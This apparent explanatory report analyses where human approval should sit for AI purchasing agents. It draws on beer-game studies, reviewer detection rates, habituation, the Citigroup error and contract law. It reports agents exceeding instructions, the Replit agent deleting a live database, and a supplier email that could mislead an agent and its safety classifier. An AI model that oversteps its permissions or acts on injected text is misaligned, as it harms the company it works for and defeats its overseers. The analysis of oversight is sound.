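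In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) used the beer game, a classic simulation of a supply chain with a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each player decides every week how much to order from the next player up the chain, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Deliveries usually take two weeks, and players pay for both surplus stock and unfilled orders. The researchers gave each role to an AI agent and ran the same 25-week game 30 times per model.

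| Model | Average total cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

On average, Qwen-3 4B's costs were 77% lower than student teams' costs, and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower. But GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average, even though customer demand was the same in every game. When Long and colleagues then held customer demand at four units a week, Qwen's orders still varied from game to game. The variation was larger further from the customer and later in the game, an effect they call the agent bullwhip.

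A company that tests its agents once on a historical week and gets a sensible order has therefore learned little. It should run the same week many times and look at the worst results. Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 attempts at each decision did not stabilise the orders. Long and colleagues attribute this to systematic errors, such as overlooking stock already on the way, which repeated attempts reproduce.

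All five models that Zhao and colleagues tested also amplified order swings in the beer game. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had no bias in the newsvendor task, amplified them the most. Giving agents more information about their partners reduced the swings considerably. Long and colleagues found that showing agents current customer demand cut costs for every model, but showing them stock levels helped little and often made the swings worse. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that sharing stock levels did help human players in Croson and Donohue's 2006 experiments. A report that helps a company's planners may therefore not help an agent.

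The beer game leaves out most of a buyer's work, including choosing suppliers and setting prices. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a simulated supermarket. Only a few of the seven models tested kept the shop going for the full 180 days, and even the best fell well short of a reference policy that had information no real manager would have. That makes the policy a harsh standard, but going out of business is a poor result by any standard. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to models gathering too little evidence before deciding.

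Long and colleagues tried two remedies for unstable orders. Training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games cut its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and halved the relative variation. That training required cost data from all four companies in the chain, which a single distributor is unlikely to have. Training each agent only on its own costs gave worse results than no training.

The cheaper remedy was to cap each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. This cut Qwen's average cost by 22%, its highest cost by 45% and its relative variation from 26% to 12%. Elsewhere the paper reports a saving of only 3% for a budget cap on the same model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Setting the cap also required knowing demand, which a forecaster may get wrong. Even with the right figure, a weekly cap at twice the distributor's normal demand would be $40,000, which would still allow the mistaken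 $33,720 order.

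## Estimating what a reviewer will catch

If no automatic check stops the order for 1,686 cartons, the distributor depends on the person reviewing it. The protection a reviewer offers depends on the detection rate, the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops. Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers supervising coding agents, so a company must be careful applying it to purchases.

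### Approval rates and detection rates

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It can ask the user for permission before running a command and present a plan for approval before starting work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

Anthropic published these figures in August to justify replacing most prompts with its own product, an automated classifier that decides whether each action is safe enough to go ahead. The company doesn't report how many prompts and plans the percentages cover, or why users rejected them.

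Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. Suppose a share b of all proposals is bad, the reviewer's detection rate is d, and the reviewer also rejects a share f of the good proposals. Then

share rejected = b × d + (1 − b) × f.

Two reviewers with the same 3% rejection rate can catch very different shares of the dangerous commands. If 3% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects 3% of commands and catches every dangerous one, while someone who rejects 3% at random catches only 3% of the dangerous ones. Similarly, a planner who approves 51 of the distributor's 52 weekly orders may be careless, or there may have been only one bad order that year.

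To measure the detection rate, somebody has to know which proposals were bad. The easiest way is to plant some.

### The planted command

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

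Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier, rather than from the classifier alone, would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands it missed.

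Testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

The 13.6% figure could be too low or too high for ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a developer whose own database was in danger might look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and these commands were clearly dangerous.

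The study also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some idea of the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The version it describes blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own employees, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic says the classifier is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and its August post still recommends that people review changes to such infrastructure.

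Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as the tester study but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

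### When the request is easier to understand

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

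Two differences probably explain much of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including any amount of money, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary ones. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since somebody who approved the lounge pass may have read the request and liked the idea, especially as the money wasn't real.

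A planner reviewing the distributor's order has some advantages over Anthropic's testers. "1,686 cartons at $20" is easier to read than a computer command, and the planner knows the product and will hear about it if the warehouse fills up. In Baek and colleagues' classroom experiment, reviewers improved a model's orders on average. But bad orders are rarer than Yan's unrequested actions, and 1,686 doesn't look dangerous unless the planner remembers the usual order is 1,086.

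Until the distributor has tested its own planners, it could use several assumed detection rates. The inflated order costs it $3,600 more than the correct one. If a planner who notices the problem always corrects the order fully, the average remaining loss for each rate is as follows.

| Assumed detection rate | Where the figure comes from | Average loss left per inflated order |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $3,420 |
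| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | $3,110 |
| 59.6% | Yan's participants who approved every action | $1,454 |

None of these people were reviewing purchase orders, so the table shows a range to plan for rather than a forecast. Even at the highest rate, the distributor bears 40% of the loss.

### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they meet it without consequences. Someone who has dismissed a hundred harmless warnings is likely to pay less attention to the next one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it, and it can affect even the first proposal. A planner might order 1,686 cartons because the system recommended them, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

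*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on both problems. Studies of security warnings found that repeated exposure can reduce attention, and research on automation distinguishes appropriate reliance from misuse (relying too much) and disuse (relying too little). Disuse could hurt the distributor too, because a planner who has seen one false promotion forecast might start cutting correct ones.

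Fewer requests or a fresh reviewer should help with habituation. To counter automation bias, the reviewer needs something independent to compare the proposal with, such as the median of the last eight weeks' sales.

Habituation can explain only some of the misses in Anthropic's tester study, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. If habituation caused all of the later fall in detection, removing it would bring detection back to only about 17%. Automation bias might account for many of the remaining misses, but some testers may not have understood the command or cared what happened in a test environment.

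#### Reviewers of agent-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of changing behaviour. It studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project that somebody reviews before it becomes part of the project. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

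| | Reviewers' earliest reviews | Reviewers' latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The table compares the first and last tenths of the reviews, sorted by the reviewer's experience at the time. Comparing each reviewer's first half of reviews with their second half shows a smaller change, with the average approval rate rising from 30.5% to 36.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became stricter.

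Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. The agents also were not submitting smaller changes, which would have been easier to approve.

But Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code was improving. The agents received updates during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. That pattern doesn't rule out better code, which would also leave reviewers with less to comment on.

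The median time from the agent's submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Most of those hours may be waiting time, and Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is a likelier explanation for the increase than more careful reading. With a similar delay at the distributor, the forecast or the supplier's offer could expire before the planner opened the request.

#### What practitioners say they do

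Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The percentages total more than 100, so some people evidently do different things at different times. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described seeing similar requests repeatedly until "I stopped caring".

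The 47.7% figure is self-reported, and the researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media. Few people like to admit that they approve things without reading them, and even a careful reader may miss a bad proposal, so the figure can't serve as a detection rate.

More than three quarters of the survey's respondents said they take extra care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. The inflated order might not stand out in either way, because the procurement agent places an order every week and the message may come with an ordinary reason, such as rising demand.

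#### Reports of things going wrong

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage.

The researchers identified user review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, actions went ahead under automatic approval, typically because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A few reports fall into both groups.

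These numbers can't show how often reviewers fail, because people post when an agent deletes their files but rarely when they reject a request in time. They do show that some failures have little to do with attention. A user asked to approve a setup script can't tell from the request what the script will do, however long they look at it. A planner can't judge "buy 1,686 cartons at $20" without the sales history.

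Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. That is plausible and fits Anthropic's data, though a collection of reports can't prove why people switched the prompts off.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A professional can approve an enormous mistake even without an AI agent. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

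Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), together fined the firm about £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader did check the size of the sale. The field the trader looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by a price of about $7,684. But a data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

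A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader overrode the other 646 together, without scrolling through them. One warning was about the sale's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value.

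The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box showing that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale. Further automatic controls stopped or suspended most of the rest, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

The trader also approved the final box, which contained the right total, so the unreadable list of warnings doesn't fully explain the error. Habituation might explain that approval if traders saw the same box all day. Or the trader, having just checked the size, may have considered the matter settled. It isn't clear from the notices which explanation is right.

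The same trader discovered the mistake. Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader opened a risk system, expecting to see that the desk would gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares. Instead it showed a fast-growing $800 million position in the opposite direction. The trader realised something was wrong and cancelled the order after several attempts. The figure in the risk system was far smaller than $196 billion, but it contradicted a specific expectation. This is a reason for the distributor to show the planner the usual quantity beside the proposed one.

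The London desk also had no automatic hard block on the total value of a set of orders, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concludes that such a block would have prevented the incident. A hard block at the distributor's $50,000 limit would stop a typing error that turned 1,000 cartons into 10,000.

Citigroup's case doesn't show how often traders miss errors, because regulators had no reason to write a notice about the mistakes that other traders caught at the confirmation box.

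### Whether people review parameters better than actions

Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. If so, the distributor might do better to ask its manager to approve a few parameters than to approve every order.

However, the gap could arise even if users paid equal attention to both. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject the whole plan because of one of them. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, independently of the others. The chance of rejecting a plan with n decisions is then

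1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which reaches 39% at about 16 decisions.

Plans may also be worse than individual commands, or depend more on taste. A developer might reject a good plan because they prefer a different software library. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't started yet, whereas rejecting a command can interrupt a job that is nearly finished. People who ask an agent for a plan may also be more careful than those who don't.

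More importantly, Anthropic did not plant any bad plans, so we can't tell whether users who reject 39% of plans catch all of the bad ones or hardly any. For the same reason, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention.

A plan usually concerns a task the user has just set, so the user has a fairly clear idea of what should happen. A parameter such as the distributor's $21 price ceiling also covers negotiations that may be months away.

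Yan's study comes closer to a direct test. A second group of 35 participants set rules before the simulated day began. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask or must never act. This group blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve or reject each action. Because the sample was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 32 points.

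Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them during the day. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. Yan can't explain this difference. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt they had dealt with the risk. Participants reported feeling in control whichever method they used.

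Results were better when a rule decided whether an action went ahead. "Allow" and "never" rules covered 46 unrequested actions and blocked 31 of them (67%). But the people who chose "never" may already have been more cautious, and their rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

These findings are a reason not to assume that people answer a question better when asked in advance. They are limited evidence about numerical limits, because "Ask before spending money" postpones the decision, while a $21 ceiling settles every offer above $21. Yan's participants also had no real money at stake. After the first round of recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the rule-setting group, although the result was similar when those participants were excluded.

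The better argument for reviewing parameters is that there are fewer of them than orders. Suppose the distributor ordered 500 products every week, or 26,000 orders a year. If its staff had 200 hours a year for reviews, each order would get 28 seconds. If they instead reviewed one limit per product every quarter, they could take six minutes on each, enough time to look at recent prices and ask a colleague a question.

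But a bad limit would then stay in force for 13 weekly orders. The extra time is worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate enough to make up for that, which none of these studies measured. Because the order for 1,686 cartons complied with both limits, someone would still have to look at the forecast.

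## Choosing where the approval points go

A planner could stop the mistaken order for 1,686 cartons at several points before the distributor is committed to it. Stopping it early is easy because the supplier hasn't heard about it yet, but the planner then knows less about the final deal. For each possible approval point, the distributor has to weigh how easily the order can be stopped against how much the planner knows, and decide whether a review there is worth someone's time.

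### Six possible positions

| Position | What the reviewer can know | What the company can still undo | Delay | What the review cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, before any run | Recent prices, budgets and past orders, but no actual forecast or offer | Everything | None for individual orders | A bad order inside the limits |
| Forecast release | Past sales, promotions and the forecast, but not the price | Everything | Until a planner responds | Mistakes in calculating the quantity or in bargaining |
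| Handoff to procurement | The forecast, the stock and the proposed quantity | Everything | Until a planner responds | A poor price, or a quantity that the agent changes while bargaining |
| Each offer | The supplier's replies so far and the next message | That offer | In every round | Anything that earlier messages gave away |
| Just before commitment | All the proposed terms | The whole deal, at some cost in goodwill | While the supplier waits | A better deal that the agent turned down earlier |
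| Audit afterwards | Everything, eventually including actual demand | Future orders, and this one only if the supplier allows it | None | In principle nothing, but the loss may already have happened |

For the misread bulk sale, the handoff looks like the best place for approval. The forecast, stock and order quantity are all available for the first time, and it is the last point before the supplier hears about the order. A planner can correct 1,686 cartons to 1,086 there in a few minutes. Making the same correction just before commitment means telling the supplier, after a price has been negotiated for the larger order, that the quantity has shrunk by more than a third. The supplier may well withdraw the discount.

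*Where to Put the Human*, Pan's essay for software developers, recommends a later position. In Pan's example, an agent handles a refund by looking up the customer, checking the order, calculating the amount, issuing the refund, sending a confirmation and updating the records. Pan would require approval immediately before the agent issues the refund and let every other step run automatically. A review at the end of the chain would come after the refund had been issued, and Pan calls such reviews "mostly theater".

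Pan is right about the end of the chain. But the rule identifies the last moment when an approval can prevent the loss, and an earlier review may be better. A supplier may have spent days bargaining by that moment, whereas nobody outside the company has worked on the refund before the agent issues it.

The first irreversible step can also come early in the bargaining, since the supplier may be able to bind the distributor by accepting an offer from the agent. To avoid this, the distributor could have the agent state in every message that nothing is final until the distributor confirms it in writing. The agent could then bargain without pausing for approval, though some suppliers will concede less to a buyer who can still walk away.

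Amazon Web Services' *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* summarises a 2025 talk by Dhiraj Mahapatro, one of the company's specialists. It favours checks between agents over checks inside one of them, which suits the handoff from the forecasting agent to the procurement agent. Mahapatro lists four situations that call for a person: high stakes, irreversible actions, legal requirements and the early weeks of a deployment. An order for cartons is hard to reverse but not high-stakes for most companies, so the list alone isn't enough to decide whether a person should review every order.

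An audit comes too late to correct orders from the week it examines, but it is the only review that can use actual demand. It can reveal that the forecasting agent misreads every bulk sale, and it lets the company estimate how often orders are bad. The distributor could also negotiate the right to cancel an order free of charge within 24 hours, though the supplier would probably want something in return. An audit on the same day would then protect the company almost as well as an approval before commitment, without delaying good orders.

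### When an order becomes binding

These positions depend on knowing when the commitment happens. In the United States, two companies can make a contract without anyone on either side reviewing it. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", a term broad enough to include ordinary ordering software. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

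The Act applies only when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves the rest of contract law unchanged. New York has its own statute, which doesn't mention electronic agents, but a federal law also recognises contracts they form, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

If the check on the distributor's spending limit failed and the agent ordered 2,600 cartons at $20 each, or $52,000, the supplier could probably enforce the order even though the agent had no permission to place it. Proskauer discusses a similar case, in which a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the software buys a pair for £250. It concludes that the user will generally be responsible to the seller because, under the official commentary on the Act, the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine". The user could try to recover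 the money from the software's developer, but the terms of early products tended to disclaim responsibility.

Courts may also borrow from agency law, the rules on when one person can bind another. In *Agentic AI Part II*, Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, expects them to ask whether the company that deployed the agent authorised the agent's actions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that agency law can help decide who is liable when software exceeds its authority, but warns against treating the software as a person.

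The most important distinction for the distributor is between actual authority, which is what the company permitted, and apparent authority, which is what the company led others to believe it had permitted. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to customer-service chatbots that promise discounts nobody approved. If the distributor has honoured a year of orders from its agent, the supplier has good reason to think the agent is authorised to place them. A $50,000 limit in the distributor's settings would do little to change that, because the supplier has never seen it.

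#### The United Nations model law

In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The text and official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) start from the same position as the American Act. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 6 extends this to actions based on data that keep changing, which would include an order based on a weekly forecast.

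Article 7 attributes an automated action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result doesn't change the attribution. So the distributor would normally be responsible for its agent's orders, even if a vendor ran the software.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, offers a way to escape some orders. The supplier can't rely on an order if two conditions hold:

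- the distributor could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the distributor did not expect it.

An order for 100,000 cartons from a customer that usually buys about 1,086 might meet both conditions. An order for 1,686 almost certainly would not, because customers often buy more before a promotion and the supplier can't see the forecast. Even the order for 2,600 would be a hard case. The guide's starting principle is that a company using an automated system bears the risk of its output, and a supplier could argue that a buyer who lets an agent place large orders should expect it to do so.

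#### Writing the limits into the contract

The parties can agree on a clearer rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for this, in a working document dated 28 May that the European Law Institute has not approved. Under several of its options, a buyer is not responsible for an "unexpected outcome", which the parties can define as an action outside the parameters in their contract. In one version, the buyer has to object promptly or accept the order. In another, both sides review the action together and can agree to drop it.

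The simplest version for the distributor would be a clause making any order above $50,000 invalid until a named manager confirms it. The supplier would then know about the limit and could not reasonably rely on an unconfirmed order above it. The distributor should be careful about which limits it discloses, though, because a supplier that sees the $21 price ceiling in the contract will know exactly how much to ask for.

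None of this helps with the order for 1,686 cartons. That order was within the limits, so the distributor authorised it under almost any legal theory. A person can stop it only if the approval comes before the acceptance.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether the distributor should pay for that approval depends on how often it would prevent a loss. Let p be the chance that an order is bad, d the reviewer's detection rate and L the loss that the reviewer can still prevent. A review is worth having when

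p × d × L > R + D + W,

where R is the cost of the reviewer's time, D is the average cost of the delay and W is the average cost of wrongly rejecting or cutting good orders.

Suppose 2% of orders are bad, or about one a year for a product ordered weekly, and each loses $3,600, as the misread bulk sale did. A review takes ten minutes of a planner's time, which costs $10. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, each review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.136 × $3,600 = $9.79, slightly less than it costs. At a 60% detection rate, about what Yan's participants achieved, it prevents an average loss of $43.20.

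The 13.6% comes from people approving a coding agent's commands, so the gap between $9.79 and $10 is not a good reason to cancel a purchasing review. The calculation is more useful for showing what the decision depends on. The company pays for every review but benefits only when an order is bad and the reviewer notices. Mahapatro's argument that a human checkpoint costs a trivial amount compared with a wrong irreversible action is true of one wrong action, but it doesn't account for the cost of reviews that catch nothing.

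The same calculation rules out reviewing every offer in this example. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 0.02 × $3,600 = $72 per order. If the agent sends three versions of its terms to each of three suppliers, reviewing all nine messages costs $90. A company mainly worried about bad prices or leaked information would need to estimate those losses separately.

#### Delays and wrongly rejected orders

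Delay can easily cost more than the reviewer's time. The distributor clears its stock every week, so if an order misses the supplier's deadline, the distributor has nothing to sell and loses about $11,484 in profit. At the 60% detection rate, the benefit left after paying the planner is $33.20 per order. If waiting for approval made about one order in 350 miss the deadline, the losses would cancel that benefit.

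AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies building agents on Amazon's cloud, advises sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking makes sense when the action is deleting a database, but it would be expensive for the distributor, because even the mistaken order for 1,686 cartons earns $7,884 in a normal week. A better default would be an order for 1,000 cartons that a manager has approved in advance. When the normal forecast is right, that order earns on average only about $127 a week less than the best quantity would.

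For the same reason, the planner needs to be able to edit the order. The $3,600 saving depends on the planner changing the order from 1,686 to 1,086. If the planner can only reject the order and nothing replaces it, the distributor ends up worse off than if the planner had approved it without reading it.

A careful planner will also cut some good orders. Suppose the promotion is real, demand is 1,600 and the planner reduces the order to 1,086 anyway. The distributor loses $5,652, considerably more than it loses by letting the false forecast through. One such mistake in 200 orders costs an average of about $28 an order. If the planner must choose between the two quantities, cutting the order pays only when the planner is at least 61% sure that the rise is false.

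### Reviewing 300 orders or 12 sets of limits

Suppose the distributor places 300 orders like this every week, for different products. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. If the products fall into 12 groups, each with its own limits, reviewing each group's limits for 30 minutes takes six hours in total. Doing this once a quarter replaces 650 hours of order reviews.

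This comparison slightly overstates how well the limits work, because the mistaken order was within them. A more useful comparison adds a third plan, in which a program checks every forecast against recent sales and sends only the unusual ones to a planner. In this hypothetical example, six of the 300 orders are bad, and the program flags 30, including five of the bad ones.

| What people review | Time | Cost at $60 an hour | Weekly loss prevented at 13.6% detection | Weekly loss prevented at 60% detection |
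|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 orders | 50 hours a week | $3,000 a week | $2,938 | $12,960 |
| The 30 flagged orders | 5 hours a week | $300 a week | $2,448 | $10,800 |
| The 12 sets of limits | 6 hours per review | $360 per review | None of this loss | None of this loss |

Reviewing the flagged orders is worthwhile even if the planner misses most of the bad ones, because one in six flagged orders is bad. Only one of the other 270 orders is bad. Reviewing them costs $2,700 and prevents at most $2,160 in losses.

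The program's accuracy is an assumption, and a less accurate program would make the full review look better. But the 60% in the top row is probably optimistic, because Yan's participants had far fewer decisions to make. A planner with 300 orders is unlikely to stay as alert or to spend the full ten minutes on each.

The limits are still worth their six hours because they stop the agent from paying $25 a carton and can include the rule that decides which forecasts the program flags. A manager who approves "escalate any forecast more than 30% above the eight-week median" does more to prevent the $3,600 error than one who approves a $50,000 ceiling.

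### What deployed agents ask people to approve

Most companies that make agents combine several kinds of approval, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which surveyed 21 agent systems in May using public information up to April. Most of these systems are coding agents or general platforms, so the survey describes what software makers offer and can't show what purchasing departments choose.

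| What the user does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Sets the scope, such as which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 16 of 21 |
| Approves actions while the agent is working | 15 of 21 |
| Writes rules for the agent | 14 of 21 |

Approvals usually cover a single command or call to another service, and the user often sees little more than its raw text. But Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code, and some systems ask only when an action would exceed the agent's current permissions.

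The user can normally allow or refuse an action, often with an option to remember the answer. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the action, an option the distributor's planner needs. Wang and colleagues found that an "always allow" button is the most common way to reduce the number of prompts. Each click on that button is in effect a small standing approval, given mid-task by somebody who wants to get on with the work.

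#### Approving every external action

The best argument for having people approve everything that leaves the company is that they know things the software doesn't. Wang and colleagues argue that instructions are too vague for a second model to judge reliably whether an action matches what the user wants. They say better models won't fully solve this, because the instructions leave out information the model would need. A planner may know, for instance, that the customer who bought 600 extra cartons was catering for a wedding fair.

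That argument has some merit, but much of the missing information is in a database, and a program that looked up the customer's history might learn as much as the planner. Wang and colleagues also treat the popularity of human approvals as evidence that they work, but companies could just as well add them because they are easy to build and make the user responsible for what happens next.

AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, and recommends sorting actions by risk instead. Under its guidance, reading data needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and financial transactions and external communications need something stricter. Almost everything a procurement agent does is a financial transaction or an external communication, so the distributor would still end up sending nearly everything to a person. Sorting by risk may work for an agent that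 mostly reads files.

#### Approving limits and exceptions

People who prefer to approve limits can argue that ordinary code can check a limit, such as a $21 ceiling, exactly. In Wang and colleagues' example, a rule that an agent may read only its project folder is unambiguous, whereas deciding whether a password file is "relevant" to fixing a web application requires judgement.

AWS permits standing approvals for routine operations but wants each one to cover a specific command, set of parameters or resource. The company should be able to audit and revoke them, and the riskier ones should either expire unless somebody confirms them or not be granted at all. AWS advises against approving a whole type of operation without restricting its parameters. The distributor's limit of $50,000 an order is close to that kind of approval, because it doesn't restrict the product, supplier or quantity.

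The main objection is that nobody can foresee every situation, so people set limits generously and then widen them. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep and found that few systems make it easy to narrow a permission again. They cite the coding company Replit, whose agent deleted a live database in July 2025, and trace the deletion to settings that let the agent change live data during development work.

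#### Letting automated checks replace most prompts

The best evidence for replacing prompts with automated checks is Anthropic's tester study, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier Anthropic report of 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code worked in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't reach anything important. Procurement has no real equivalent of a sandbox, because an order is useless until it reaches the supplier.

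The text that misleads an agent can also mislead the model checking it. If a supplier's email falsely claims that planning has already approved a larger order, both models may accept the claim. AWS therefore says that a model exposed to the same untrusted text must not make the final decision on how risky a request is, and recommends fixed rules instead. For example, a program can compare 1,686 cartons with the eight-week median without reading the email.

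Wang and colleagues report that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That finding was soon out of date, because by August Anthropic had made its classifier the default in Claude Code, one of the 21 systems.

Based on the numbers, routine orders like the distributor's are better handled by fixed checks on every order, with people reviewing the limits and whatever the checks flag. Having people approve every order makes the most sense at the start, when nobody knows how often the agents make mistakes. Mahapatro recommends starting with as much human involvement as possible and removing a checkpoint once the agent's results are consistently good, its records look normal and people are making fewer corrections. Relying on the last sign is risky, because reviewers also make fewer corrections when they stop reading.

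### Whether European law requires an approval

A legal duty to obtain approval would override all these calculations. Neither the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor its AI Act contains a general rule against letting AI send contracts to suppliers without human approval, although Revilla and Saenz cite both laws when they advise against the practice.

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment, education, credit scoring of individuals and law enforcement. Ordering cartons from a wholesaler isn't on the list. But a procurement agent could be high-risk in unusual cases, for example if it selected individual freelancers, because the employment category covers access to self-employment.

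Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The provider has to design the system so that people can understand it, watch for problems, override its results and stop it. These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

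Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right belongs to human beings, so a supplier that is a limited company can't invoke it. A self-employed supplier might be able to, for instance if software alone rejected a bid on which the supplier's income depended. There are exceptions, including one for decisions necessary to enter into a contract with the person, but the person can then usually ask for a human to review the case.

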